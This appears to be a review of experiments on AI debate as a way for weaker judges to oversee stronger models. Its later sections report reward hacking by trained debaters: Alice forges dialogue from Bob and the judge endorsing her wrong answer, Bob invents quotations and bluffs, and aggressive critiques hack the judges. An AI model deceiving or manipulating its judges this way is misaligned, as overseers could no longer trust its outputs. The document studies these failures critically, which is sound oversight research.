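Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. This is the paper's largest figure, but debate itself improved their accuracy by only 6.9 points. The rest of the gap arose mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. Sceptics gained about as much from debate, 7 points, but they also improved with consultancy.

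The sceptics were initially almost as accurate as the others, at 62 per cent against 64. Their general outlook evidently led them to few extra wrong answers on these claims, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it could have been about whether debate can overcome a false belief.

### A larger test of false beliefs

Carro and colleagues chose their questions so that a false general belief would lead to wrong answers. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about and wrote a true and a false general view of each. For example, somebody who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also believe that American policy on them in the 1970s focused on exploratory research, when in fact it constrained an existing market. About half of the judges held the false general view.

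Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for opposite answers. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. The experiment had 507 participants, and each judged one debate or consultancy.

| What the judges did | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
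| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Voted in groups, with equal votes | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Voted in groups, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the protocol had no effect. Carro and colleagues adjusted it for the number of tests they ran.

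In the first row, 38 of the 92 judges were right at first and 53 were right afterwards. This group started well below the others, which left it more room to improve. The people in the two discussion conditions had read the same kind of debate, so their answers before any discussion began measure the same effect. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 per cent. Ten points is therefore probably a better estimate of the debates' effect than the sixteen in the first row.

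Debate's advantage over consultancy is also less certain here than the table suggests. Debate improved on the judges' first answers and consultancy did not, but the difference between their final accuracies, 57.6 and 48.8 per cent, could be due to chance in groups of this size. The COVID-19 experiment is stronger evidence because it had almost 900 sessions, although they came from only 68 people.

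For the two voting rows, Carro and colleagues grouped verdicts they had already collected and counted the votes. The vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3 per cent of the time, but the individual judges were already right 61.3 per cent of the time after the debate. So the debates produced most of the 19-point rise, and voting added four points. Discussion did not improve the human groups' accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent.

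Weighting by confidence makes sense in this experiment because more confident judges were right more often. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75 per cent of the time, though only about a quarter of judges were that confident.

### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to language models that score lower than Claude Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks. The five commercial models already knew much of the material and correctly answered 85 to 93 per cent of the questions before reading anything. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85 to 79 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance, and made no clear difference to the other three. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which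 is no better than guessing.

To imitate judges with prior beliefs, the researchers instructed models to adopt either the true or the false general view. With the true view, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate after a debate, but with the false view its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the false view improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. These figures may partly measure how the models followed their instructions, which told each model to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model could give priority to either instruction.

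Panels of models did not reliably help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Judges in the minority tended to give in. In panels of three copies, those with the right answer gave in more often (25.8 per cent) than those with the wrong one (17.7 per cent). Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference by itself.

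Carro and colleagues suggest that this conformity could challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is rather indirect, because the panel members were judges comparing opinions, without a debater's incentive to find flaws in what the others said.

Their explanation for the difference between people and models is more convincing. Debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The relevant facts were probably in the models' training data but were new to most of the human judges. This would also fit the success of debates about a text hidden from the judge.

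### Changing the style of one side

Liu and colleagues tested whether a debater can win more often by arguing in a particular style. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, over six turns. Neither could invent evidence. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of the four tendencies described earlier. In the anchoring treatment, the debater kept returning to a fact from its opening. In the verbose treatment, it added a second supporting reason. In the jargon treatment, it put ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms, and in the fallacy treatment, it relied on flawed reasoning, such as presenting two options as the only ones.

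The treated side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents if they identified the culprit.

On average, the treatments moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the treated side (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single treatments ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. Each is based on about 75 judges of treated debates, and none is statistically significant alone. The experiment therefore shows that these styles as a group affect people's verdicts, but not which individual styles do.

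The researchers had also selected the treated debates for their effect. They showed each one to six language models and generated a new version unless at least one model switched to the treated side and none switched away. An ordinary speech full of jargon might well move people less than these did. But training would also select for persuasive speeches, using far more attempts and the actual judge's verdict.

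More importantly for debate protocols, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged. The opponent answered the evidence but could not point out that a technical term meant nothing or that a third option existed. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of unchallenged rhetoric. Some of the effect of verbosity may be reasonable, because the rewritten side did offer an extra reason.

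The untreated debates raise a further doubt about the statistical analysis, which assumes that a treatment helps either speaker equally. The first speaker won 66.9 per cent of the time when treated and 49.7 per cent when the opponent was treated, and the 8.6 points are half of that difference. But in the 72 untreated debates the first speaker won 70.8 per cent of the time, more often than when treated. These raw figures look more as if the treatment helped only the second speaker, though 72 verdicts are too few to settle this.

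Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when the accuser spoke second. However, the order never varied within a story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy varied from 29 per cent on one story to 72 per cent on another. Some or all of the order effect could therefore come from differences in difficulty between the stories.

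Only 30 per cent of the judges who saw a treated debate could say afterwards which side had the treatment. These judges had voted for that side less often than the others had (48 per cent against 63 per cent), but they were no better at identifying the culprit. Since they were asked after giving their verdict, some may have called a side biased simply because they had voted against it. Confidence was not a sign of accuracy in the detective debates, where the most confident judges were right less than half of the time, unlike the most confident judges of the science debates.

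### Better verdicts that still depend on style

The two experiments from October 2026 complement each other because they make different comparisons. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues compared verdicts on the same story when different sides had the treatment. They collected no answers before the debate, so their experiment cannot show whether debate helped.

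If the true and false sides are equally likely to use a persuasive style, the extra wins it brings each side roughly cancel out. Average accuracy then stays about the same even though style decided some of the verdicts, so a rise in average accuracy is not evidence that the judges ignored presentation.

The rhetoric model from earlier can put both results on one scale. A true side that wins 57.6 per cent of debates has an advantage a of about 0.31 in log-odds, and Liu and colleagues' fitted effect for a treatment is 0.37. Combining them gives:

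| Who uses the treatment | Chance that the true side wins |
|---|---|
| Neither side, or both | 58% |
| Only the true side | 66% |
| Only the false side | 49% |

The experiments used different questions and judges, so these numbers are only illustrative. Even the lowest is above the 41.3 per cent at which the judges in the science debates started. But the false side would win slightly more than half of the debates in which it alone used the treatment. Truth's advantage in one experiment is about as large as the effect of style in the other, and a debater can adopt a style simply by following a prompt.

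Who picks the sides also matters in training, because a debater can gain by switching to the true answer only if she chooses which answer to defend. Alice makes that choice in the protocols that the proofs cover, but the rules assign the sides in both experiments.

### Persuasion with nobody on the other side

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive current models are without an opponent. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

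The elite debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a conversation about something unrelated did, and the models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. This narrowed the gap but left the models about four points ahead.

The models' advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. An average conversation with a model contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters.

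Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up, with a correlation of 0.05.

The experiment used arguments about policy, so it did not compare true conclusions with false ones. Costello and colleagues (2026) made that comparison and found no consistent advantage for truth.

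The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. This is less reassuring for debate than for public opinion, because a debate judge decides right after reading the arguments, when their effect is strongest.

### What an opponent might change

Rahman and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this, because the same model argued about the same set of COVID-19 claims with and without an opponent. When a judge started with the right answer and a lone adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 49 per cent of the time. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of all consultancies but only 8.6 per cent of debates, even though every debate included somebody arguing for the wrong answer and only about half of the consultancies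 did. Sceptical judges changed their answers in much the same pattern under both protocols.

A debater also gains no advantage from volume when the opponent has the same word limit. In the debates with 100 words a turn, neither side could overwhelm the other with 37 claims. Equal limits help less when a false claim takes far fewer words to make than to refute. The opponent must then choose which claims to answer, and the judge may believe the rest. Letting the judge verify quotations, as Michael and colleagues did, would expose some false claims without using any of the opponent's words.

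None of these experiments tested the protocols in the proofs. The judges read and weighed a whole exchange, whereas the judge in a decomposition answers one leaf question. People might do much better on a single small question, or they might do worse without the context. The researchers also chose the claims before the debates. Carro and colleagues point out that their results therefore describe average performance and give little evidence about the claims an adversary would pick because judges get them wrong.

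The largest gap in the three recent debate experiments is that none of the debaters had been trained on thousands of verdicts to learn what persuades people. They were models following instructions. Liu and colleagues told their models which styles to use and did not study whether training would produce those styles. Long training against human judges could make debaters better at exposing errors, better at exploiting the judge, or both, and the experiments so far cannot show which effect would be larger.

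Such an experiment would be expensive but possible. Judges in the detective study earned $4.50 each for about 15 minutes of work. At that rate, 100,000 verdicts would cost $450,000 and take 25,000 hours, while a model can judge the same debates for far less.

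## What experiments with model judges show

Model judges let researchers run thousands of debates on questions with known answers. The debaters in the experiments below were models that followed instructions and were not trained by reinforcement learning.

### Debates about a hidden text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The debaters had the whole story, but the judge saw only the question and three rounds of argument. As in Michael and colleagues' experiments, software marked which quotations were genuine. With the most persuasive debaters, model judges were right 76 per cent of the time after a debate, 54 per cent after a consultancy and 48 per cent with no help. Human judges were right 88, 78 and 60 per cent of the time.

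Consultancy did badly with model judges partly because the judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90 per cent of the time, according to the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The consultant defended the wrong answer in half of the sessions, so a judge that always accepted its answer would be right half the time.

Khan and colleagues also asked what happens as debaters get better at winning. They measured persuasiveness by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's answer, with each debater arguing both sides. From the win rates in a tournament they calculated Elo ratings, which chess players also use. A debater with rating E₁ beats one with rating E₂ with probability

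1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time.

Neither measure requires knowing the right answer. The researchers then used the right answers to give each debater two more ratings, one for defending the truth and one for defending a falsehood. Debaters had higher ratings for defending the truth, and the gap was wider for more persuasive debaters. The judge was also more accurate when copies of a more persuasive model debated each other. The gap corresponds to the true side's advantage a in the rhetoric model. If a judge is right 76 per cent of the time, the gap is about 200 points.

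If the true side's advantage grows as debaters get better at winning, training them to win should make verdicts more accurate, even if nobody supplies the correct answers. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate.

The evidence is a correlation across 20 debaters built from four models, with some debaters strengthened by picking the most persuasive of several drafts. The result may also depend on the quotation software. Judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could both quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue, so adding free prose to the quotes helped the false side.

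### Why no theorem covers these debates

The quotation software resembles the oracle in the proofs in that it reliably checks one small fact, whether a passage occurs in the story. But the rules don't tie the verdict to that check, so a debater can win with a fake quotation or lose with only genuine ones. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that Irving and colleagues proposed a stricter protocol, in which judging one component is enough to settle the whole debate.

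Free-form debate also lets Alice argue without splitting her case into sub-claims that determine the answer, so a false claim may have no false part for Bob to pursue. Its rules don't ensure the conditions that Guan and Hou list for the prover-estimator theorem, such as a stable decomposition. Kenton and colleagues add that the theory's guarantees apply only to debaters whose training has converged, not to models that are merely following a prompt.

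Khan and colleagues also found that model judges, unlike an oracle, favoured longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, in some cases with over 98 per cent confidence both times. The researchers reduced these biases by limiting the length of speeches and judging every debate in both orders. This is sensible experimental practice, but it leaves any other biases in place.

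### When the judge can see everything

When only the debaters can see a text, debate can help the judge simply by passing on information. Kenton and colleagues tested nine sets of questions to find out whether debate also helps a judge who has the information but lacks skill. Three sets were about an article the judge couldn't see. For the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater. It also served as a judge on all nine sets, and three weaker models judged every set except the one with images.

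Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every type of task. Compared with no help at all, the results were mixed:

- **With a hidden article**, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the article worked better still.
- **With text questions and nothing hidden**, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better without it.

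More persuasive debaters again went with more accurate judges, but the effect was small and hardly visible when nothing was hidden.

Kenton and colleagues also studied debates in which one debater defended the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to the protocols in the proofs, where Alice chooses her claim. When the debater chose a wrong answer, judges noticed much more often than they did when a lone adviser chose wrongly. When the debater chose the right answer, having an opponent made judges slightly less accurate. In the terms used in the proofs, the opponent improved soundness but slightly reduced completeness.

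### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for a condition that would predict these mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, Alice solves a problem and Bob, the critic, says whether he agrees with her solution. They exchange two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy used for comparison, there is no Bob, and Alice always defends her own solution.

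The problems came from two benchmarks: CodeContests+, where the task is to write a program that passes hidden tests, and ARC-AGI-2, where it is to find the rule behind a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The judge saw the whole problem and Alice's answer. The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts for each pairing of debaters and judge. The last column gives Bob's own error rate, counting his agreement or disagreement as a verdict.

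| Debaters / judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and Bob's opening | Full debate | Bob himself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 24.2 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Grids | 37.0 | 30.3 | 20.0 | 19.3 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 21.7 | 19.5 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 10.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 16.7 | 18.1 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.3 |
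| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 25.1 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 22.4 | 23.7 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen models, for example, wrong approvals fell from 16.0 to 8.7 per cent of all verdicts. Wrong approvals do more harm in training than wrong rejections, because they reward a model for bad work.

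Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when Bob is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and when the judge checks what Bob says instead of treating it as testimony. The table supports the first condition. Bob made far fewer errors than the unaided judge in the first three rows, more in the fourth and only slightly fewer in the fifth. This may also explain the mixed results that Carro and colleagues got from model judges.

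To study checking, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own before reaching a correct verdict. The judges in the three successful pairings had done so in at least 91 per cent of full debates. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82 per cent of consultancies but only 31 per cent of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67 per cent of consultancies and 53 per cent of debates. When these two judges read only Bob's opening, the rates fell to 16 per cent for gpt-oss and 25 per cent for Qwen. No human confirmed these labels, but the gpt-oss judge's drop between consultancies and debates is too large to be explained by sampling error.

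Two programs illustrate the difference. The first had to build a tree with a given total, but it accepted some totals too small for any tree. On its own, the larger Qwen judge tried the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. After Bob pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried a three-node tree that neither debater had mentioned and found the error. The second program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right answer was 1. Bob named that input but misstated the program's output. The gpt-oss judge wrongly replied that the program handled 0 as a special case, and approved it with 99 per cent confidence.

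The question of what a short program prints for an input of 0 is about as simple as a leaf question can be. The proofs assume that the judge answers such a question correctly whatever the debaters have said about it. Here the judge could probably have worked out the answer, but the protocol didn't require it to.

The evidence that checking matters is weaker than the evidence that Bob's ability matters. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A judge that copied Bob would have had the error rates in the last column, which are close to the full-debate rates in every row. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that played Alice and Bob greatly improved verdicts after consultancy but hardly changed those after debate. This also suggests that Bob's ability was already limiting accuracy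 in debate.

The judge can safely copy Bob only while Bob is honest. Bob's instructions said that he and Alice were collaborating and that both could win, so he had no reason to attack a correct solution. Completeness requires an honest Alice to beat even a Bob who lies, but a judge that copies Bob would let him win every debate. The experiment is good evidence that an honest critic can help a weaker judge, but it doesn't show whether a dishonest critic could mislead that judge.

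In June the researchers added competition mathematics. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge scored 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy, but 0.750 when it read only the answer. It did worse after consultancy because Alice's one-sided defence misled it, and it did about as well with no speeches as it did with debate.

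### Why more rounds added little

In the three pairings where debate helped, removing the rebuttals left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Khan and colleagues had likewise found no benefit from extra rounds, and their weaker judges got worse after the second round. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant difference between one round and three.

Extra rounds help in the proofs because each one narrows the dispute, but in these experiments they only added text for the judge to weigh. The result is therefore not strong evidence against a theory in which longer debates decide harder problems.

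The tasks that Elasky and colleagues chose also need little debate. A program is correct if it gives the right output for every input, so if Alice's program is wrong, Bob can prove it with one input. That is the two-message debate from the 2018 paper, with the judge checking the input that Bob names. A perfect judge would gain nothing from a third message. But no single message can reduce a claim such as the one about 99 research papers to something the judge can check. To test whether longer debates help, researchers would need tasks of that sort and rules that force each round to narrow the question.

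### A little verification can hurt

*Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, a proposal on the research-funding site Manifund, describes a 2026 experiment in which giving the judge a way to check claims, rather than take them on trust, made it worse at judging.

The experimenter had a model write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could both see the relevant description, debated each question three times. The judge could not see the description, but could check a few factual claims from the debate with an oracle. The oracle was another copy of the model that could see the description and could answer only "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

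| Claims the judge could check | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Letting the larger judge check one claim raised its wrong verdicts from 6 to 28 in 318 debates. That increase is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for the three debates on each question. The smaller judge's increase with one check could easily be chance, and so could the larger judge's perfect score with 20 checks, which comes from only 39 debates. If the larger judge's true error rate were still 5.3 per cent, it would get all 39 right about 12 per cent of the time.

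When checking turned a right verdict into a wrong one, the larger judge had usually picked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had called it false. One question was whether, according to the text, a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text described the payment but mentioned no dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed" instead of "no". Manifund's proposal attributes this problem largely to the oracle's design and includes a repeat of the experiment with a better oracle and stronger models.

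The smaller judge usually erred by picking a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater, then giving that debater the win when the oracle correctly confirmed it. A better oracle would not prevent this mistake, because the oracle already did everything the proofs require of it. The problem was that the judge chose the question and decided what the answer meant. In cross-examination, Bob chooses the question and the rules fix what the answer means.

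## What happens when debaters are trained to win over the judge

The debaters in the previous experiments followed instructions and were never trained on the judge's verdicts. Training makes the judge's flaws matter more, because it reinforces false arguments that score well just as it reinforces sound ones. If a prompted model happens to exploit a flaw in the judge once in 1,000 speeches, the effect on average accuracy is too small to notice. After training, the model may exploit the same flaw in nearly every speech.

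Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect without an opposing debater. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and training favoured the answers it accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 89 per cent after. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after the Qwen model was trained.

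Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning in writing before it answered. With ordinary reasoning, the gap between the share of answers accepted and the share correct was 9 to 13 points instead of 74, because far fewer answers were wrong. Developers may be able to look for a judge's weak points in advance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which published tricks a model picks up when it trains against a particular judge.

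Training debaters can change three things, which need not move together:

- **The answers:** how often Alice's own answer is right.
- **The verdicts:** how often the judge's decision is right.
- **The arguments:** whether what Alice and Bob tell the judge is true.

The first matters most to a developer who stops running debates after training and uses only Alice's answers. A developer who keeps running debates to check Alice's work also needs good verdicts.

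### Debaters who learned to quote

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from training debaters. Another researcher's 2023 attempt had found none. Each debater was assigned a side on questions about stories that the judge could not read. The debater was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on earlier human verdicts. On each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played the debate to the end from each one and trained the debater towards the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

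The model's estimated win rate against other versions from the same training run rose from 31 to 67 per cent. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained model debated each other. Training a single consultant in the same way made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

The trained debater quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than it had at the start, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not judged during training. Debaters that did well with one judge also did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultant had apparently learned some tactics that worked mainly on the judge it trained against.

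Bob's rebuttals added little to the judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77 per cent of the time after a debate, 75 per cent after reading two consultants side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's speeches, and 68 per cent with a single consultant. They were as accurate after one-round debates, which allowed no rebuttals, as after two-round debates. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from seeing the case for both answers.

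This experiment concerns verdicts only. Since the researchers assigned the sides, Alice had no answer of her own to improve.

### Mathematics with a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which Alice chose her own answers. The problems resembled those in a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, because developers who had such answers for the tasks they care about would have no reason to train against a judge.

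The model being trained played both debaters and was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The trained model solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more.

Alice wrote a solution and Bob wrote a critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct, and each debater's reward was their share of the votes. Before writing, both could reason out of sight of the judge and each other. For comparison, the researchers trained Alice alone against the same judge, and trained another copy of Alice with rewards based on the true answers. All accuracies below are for problems outside the training set.

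| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy of her answers | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. This gain was only two points, measured from four debate runs, three single-player runs and one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

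The last column matters more because a developer without the true answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks, and so cannot stop training there. In the single-player runs, the reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall. This is the usual sign of reward hacking, where a model earns more reward without doing the task better.

The researchers measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. It is more informative than the share of right verdicts when most solutions are correct. For example, if 75 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge that approves nearly everything is right about 75 per cent of the time, but its coefficient is close to 0. The coefficient declined steadily when Alice trained alone and held up for much longer when Bob was present.

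Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. She therefore changed less per step than in the single-player runs. A single-player run at the same slow pace would show how much of the difference is due to Bob.

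### What Alice wrote when nobody answered her

In the single-player runs, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who was not in the game. She did this in about 90 per cent of solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 per cent of the way through. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

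One problem shows how this worked. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 through 9, in that order, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters?

Alice answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters are left. She assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 next. But the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. After her argument, Alice wrote made-up lines for Bob and the judge, in which Bob failed to find a flaw and the judge praised her logic. The real judge repeated her reasoning and voted for her.

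These tricks were absent late in the debate runs, although Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, she minimised an expression by using a value it could not take. Bob identified the value and explained why it was impossible, within a limit of 100 words. The judge confirmed this with its own algebra and ruled against Alice. The critique worked as it is meant to in theory, by directing a weaker judge to the step that mattered.

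### Bob's bluffs and the word limit

Bob's critiques were often less useful. Early in training he conceded when he could find no fault, but by the end he rarely did. He complained, for example, that a problem left unclear whether its numbers were real or complex. One version of his instructions told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and the other told him to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way under both, because he earned reward only for votes against her.

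In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters that demanded the judge reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The judge already had instructions to ignore persuasive language and a warning that Bob would look for flaws in correct solutions too.

All the debate results above depend on limiting Bob's critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that current models trained by debate will learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

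A 150-word limit stops Bob from overwhelming the judge with text, but it also stops him from explaining errors that need more words. It doesn't make him honest either, since a false accusation can be very short. Carro and colleagues therefore describe preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge, though they call debate a promising way to train models.

In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues accept that Bob may lie. They plan to keep only Alice's first answer, so they compare Bob to a highly motivated defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. But his lies can still affect Alice's answers through her reward, and they are harmless to her training only as long as correct solutions continue to earn more reward than wrong ones.

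### A weaker judge and the right of reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They compared Alice alone, Alice followed by Bob, and a version in which Alice could also reply to Bob.

The weakened judge's performance held up best with all three speeches and worst with one, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of a single critique under the normal judge. A rebuttal showed no benefit in preliminary runs with the normal judge. Extra rounds had also helped little in prompted debates, so the value of another speech may depend on how much help the judge needs.

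The added speeches were not more honest. Facing the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accused her of misreading the problem. In her rebuttals, Alice responded with capital letters and accusations of her own. The judge nevertheless focused more on the mathematics when it saw the rebuttal, and its verdicts got worse more slowly.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give a convincing wrong answer. At first she obeyed, and once wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. But training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. Evidently, it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending an error. The researchers also told Bob, facing the weakened judge, to argue for whichever verdict was false. He kept inventing errors throughout training and the verdicts were worse, but Alice's accuracy still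 improved about as much as in a normal debate. Prompting is a fairly mild test, however, because a model may give up prompted instructions more easily than misleading habits from earlier training.

### Better answers from worse verdicts

The same separation is sharper in a smaller study. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. One judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the other was the same Qwen model as the debaters.

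With the weaker judge, debate produced more accurate answers than training Alice alone against the judge, but less accurate answers than training on the true answers. With the stronger judge, all the methods did about equally well, probably because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

The verdicts got worse, most of all in debates with four speeches, where Bob gave the second and fourth. After about 50 training steps, the weaker judge began to reject more and more correct solutions. Bob had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the four-speech debates, he often began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, which left Alice nothing to answer, and then attacked it in his final speech. The stronger judge was also misled, though more slowly and less often.

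Alice can improve even when the judge keeps rejecting correct work, because her training depends on how her attempts compare with one another. Wells and colleagues had her attempt each problem eight times and subtracted the average reward from each attempt's reward. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of solutions are correct, and that the judge at first accepts 90 per cent of correct solutions and 60 per cent of wrong ones. Bob then learns to bluff, and the judge accepts only 40 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The share of right verdicts drops from 85 to 45 per cent, but a correct solution still earns 0.3 more than a wrong one on average, so Alice has as much reason as before to be right.

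This stops working if Bob gets the judge to reject nearly everything. Correct and wrong solutions then earn Alice almost the same reward, so the reward hardly helps her distinguish them. That may be why her accuracy collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

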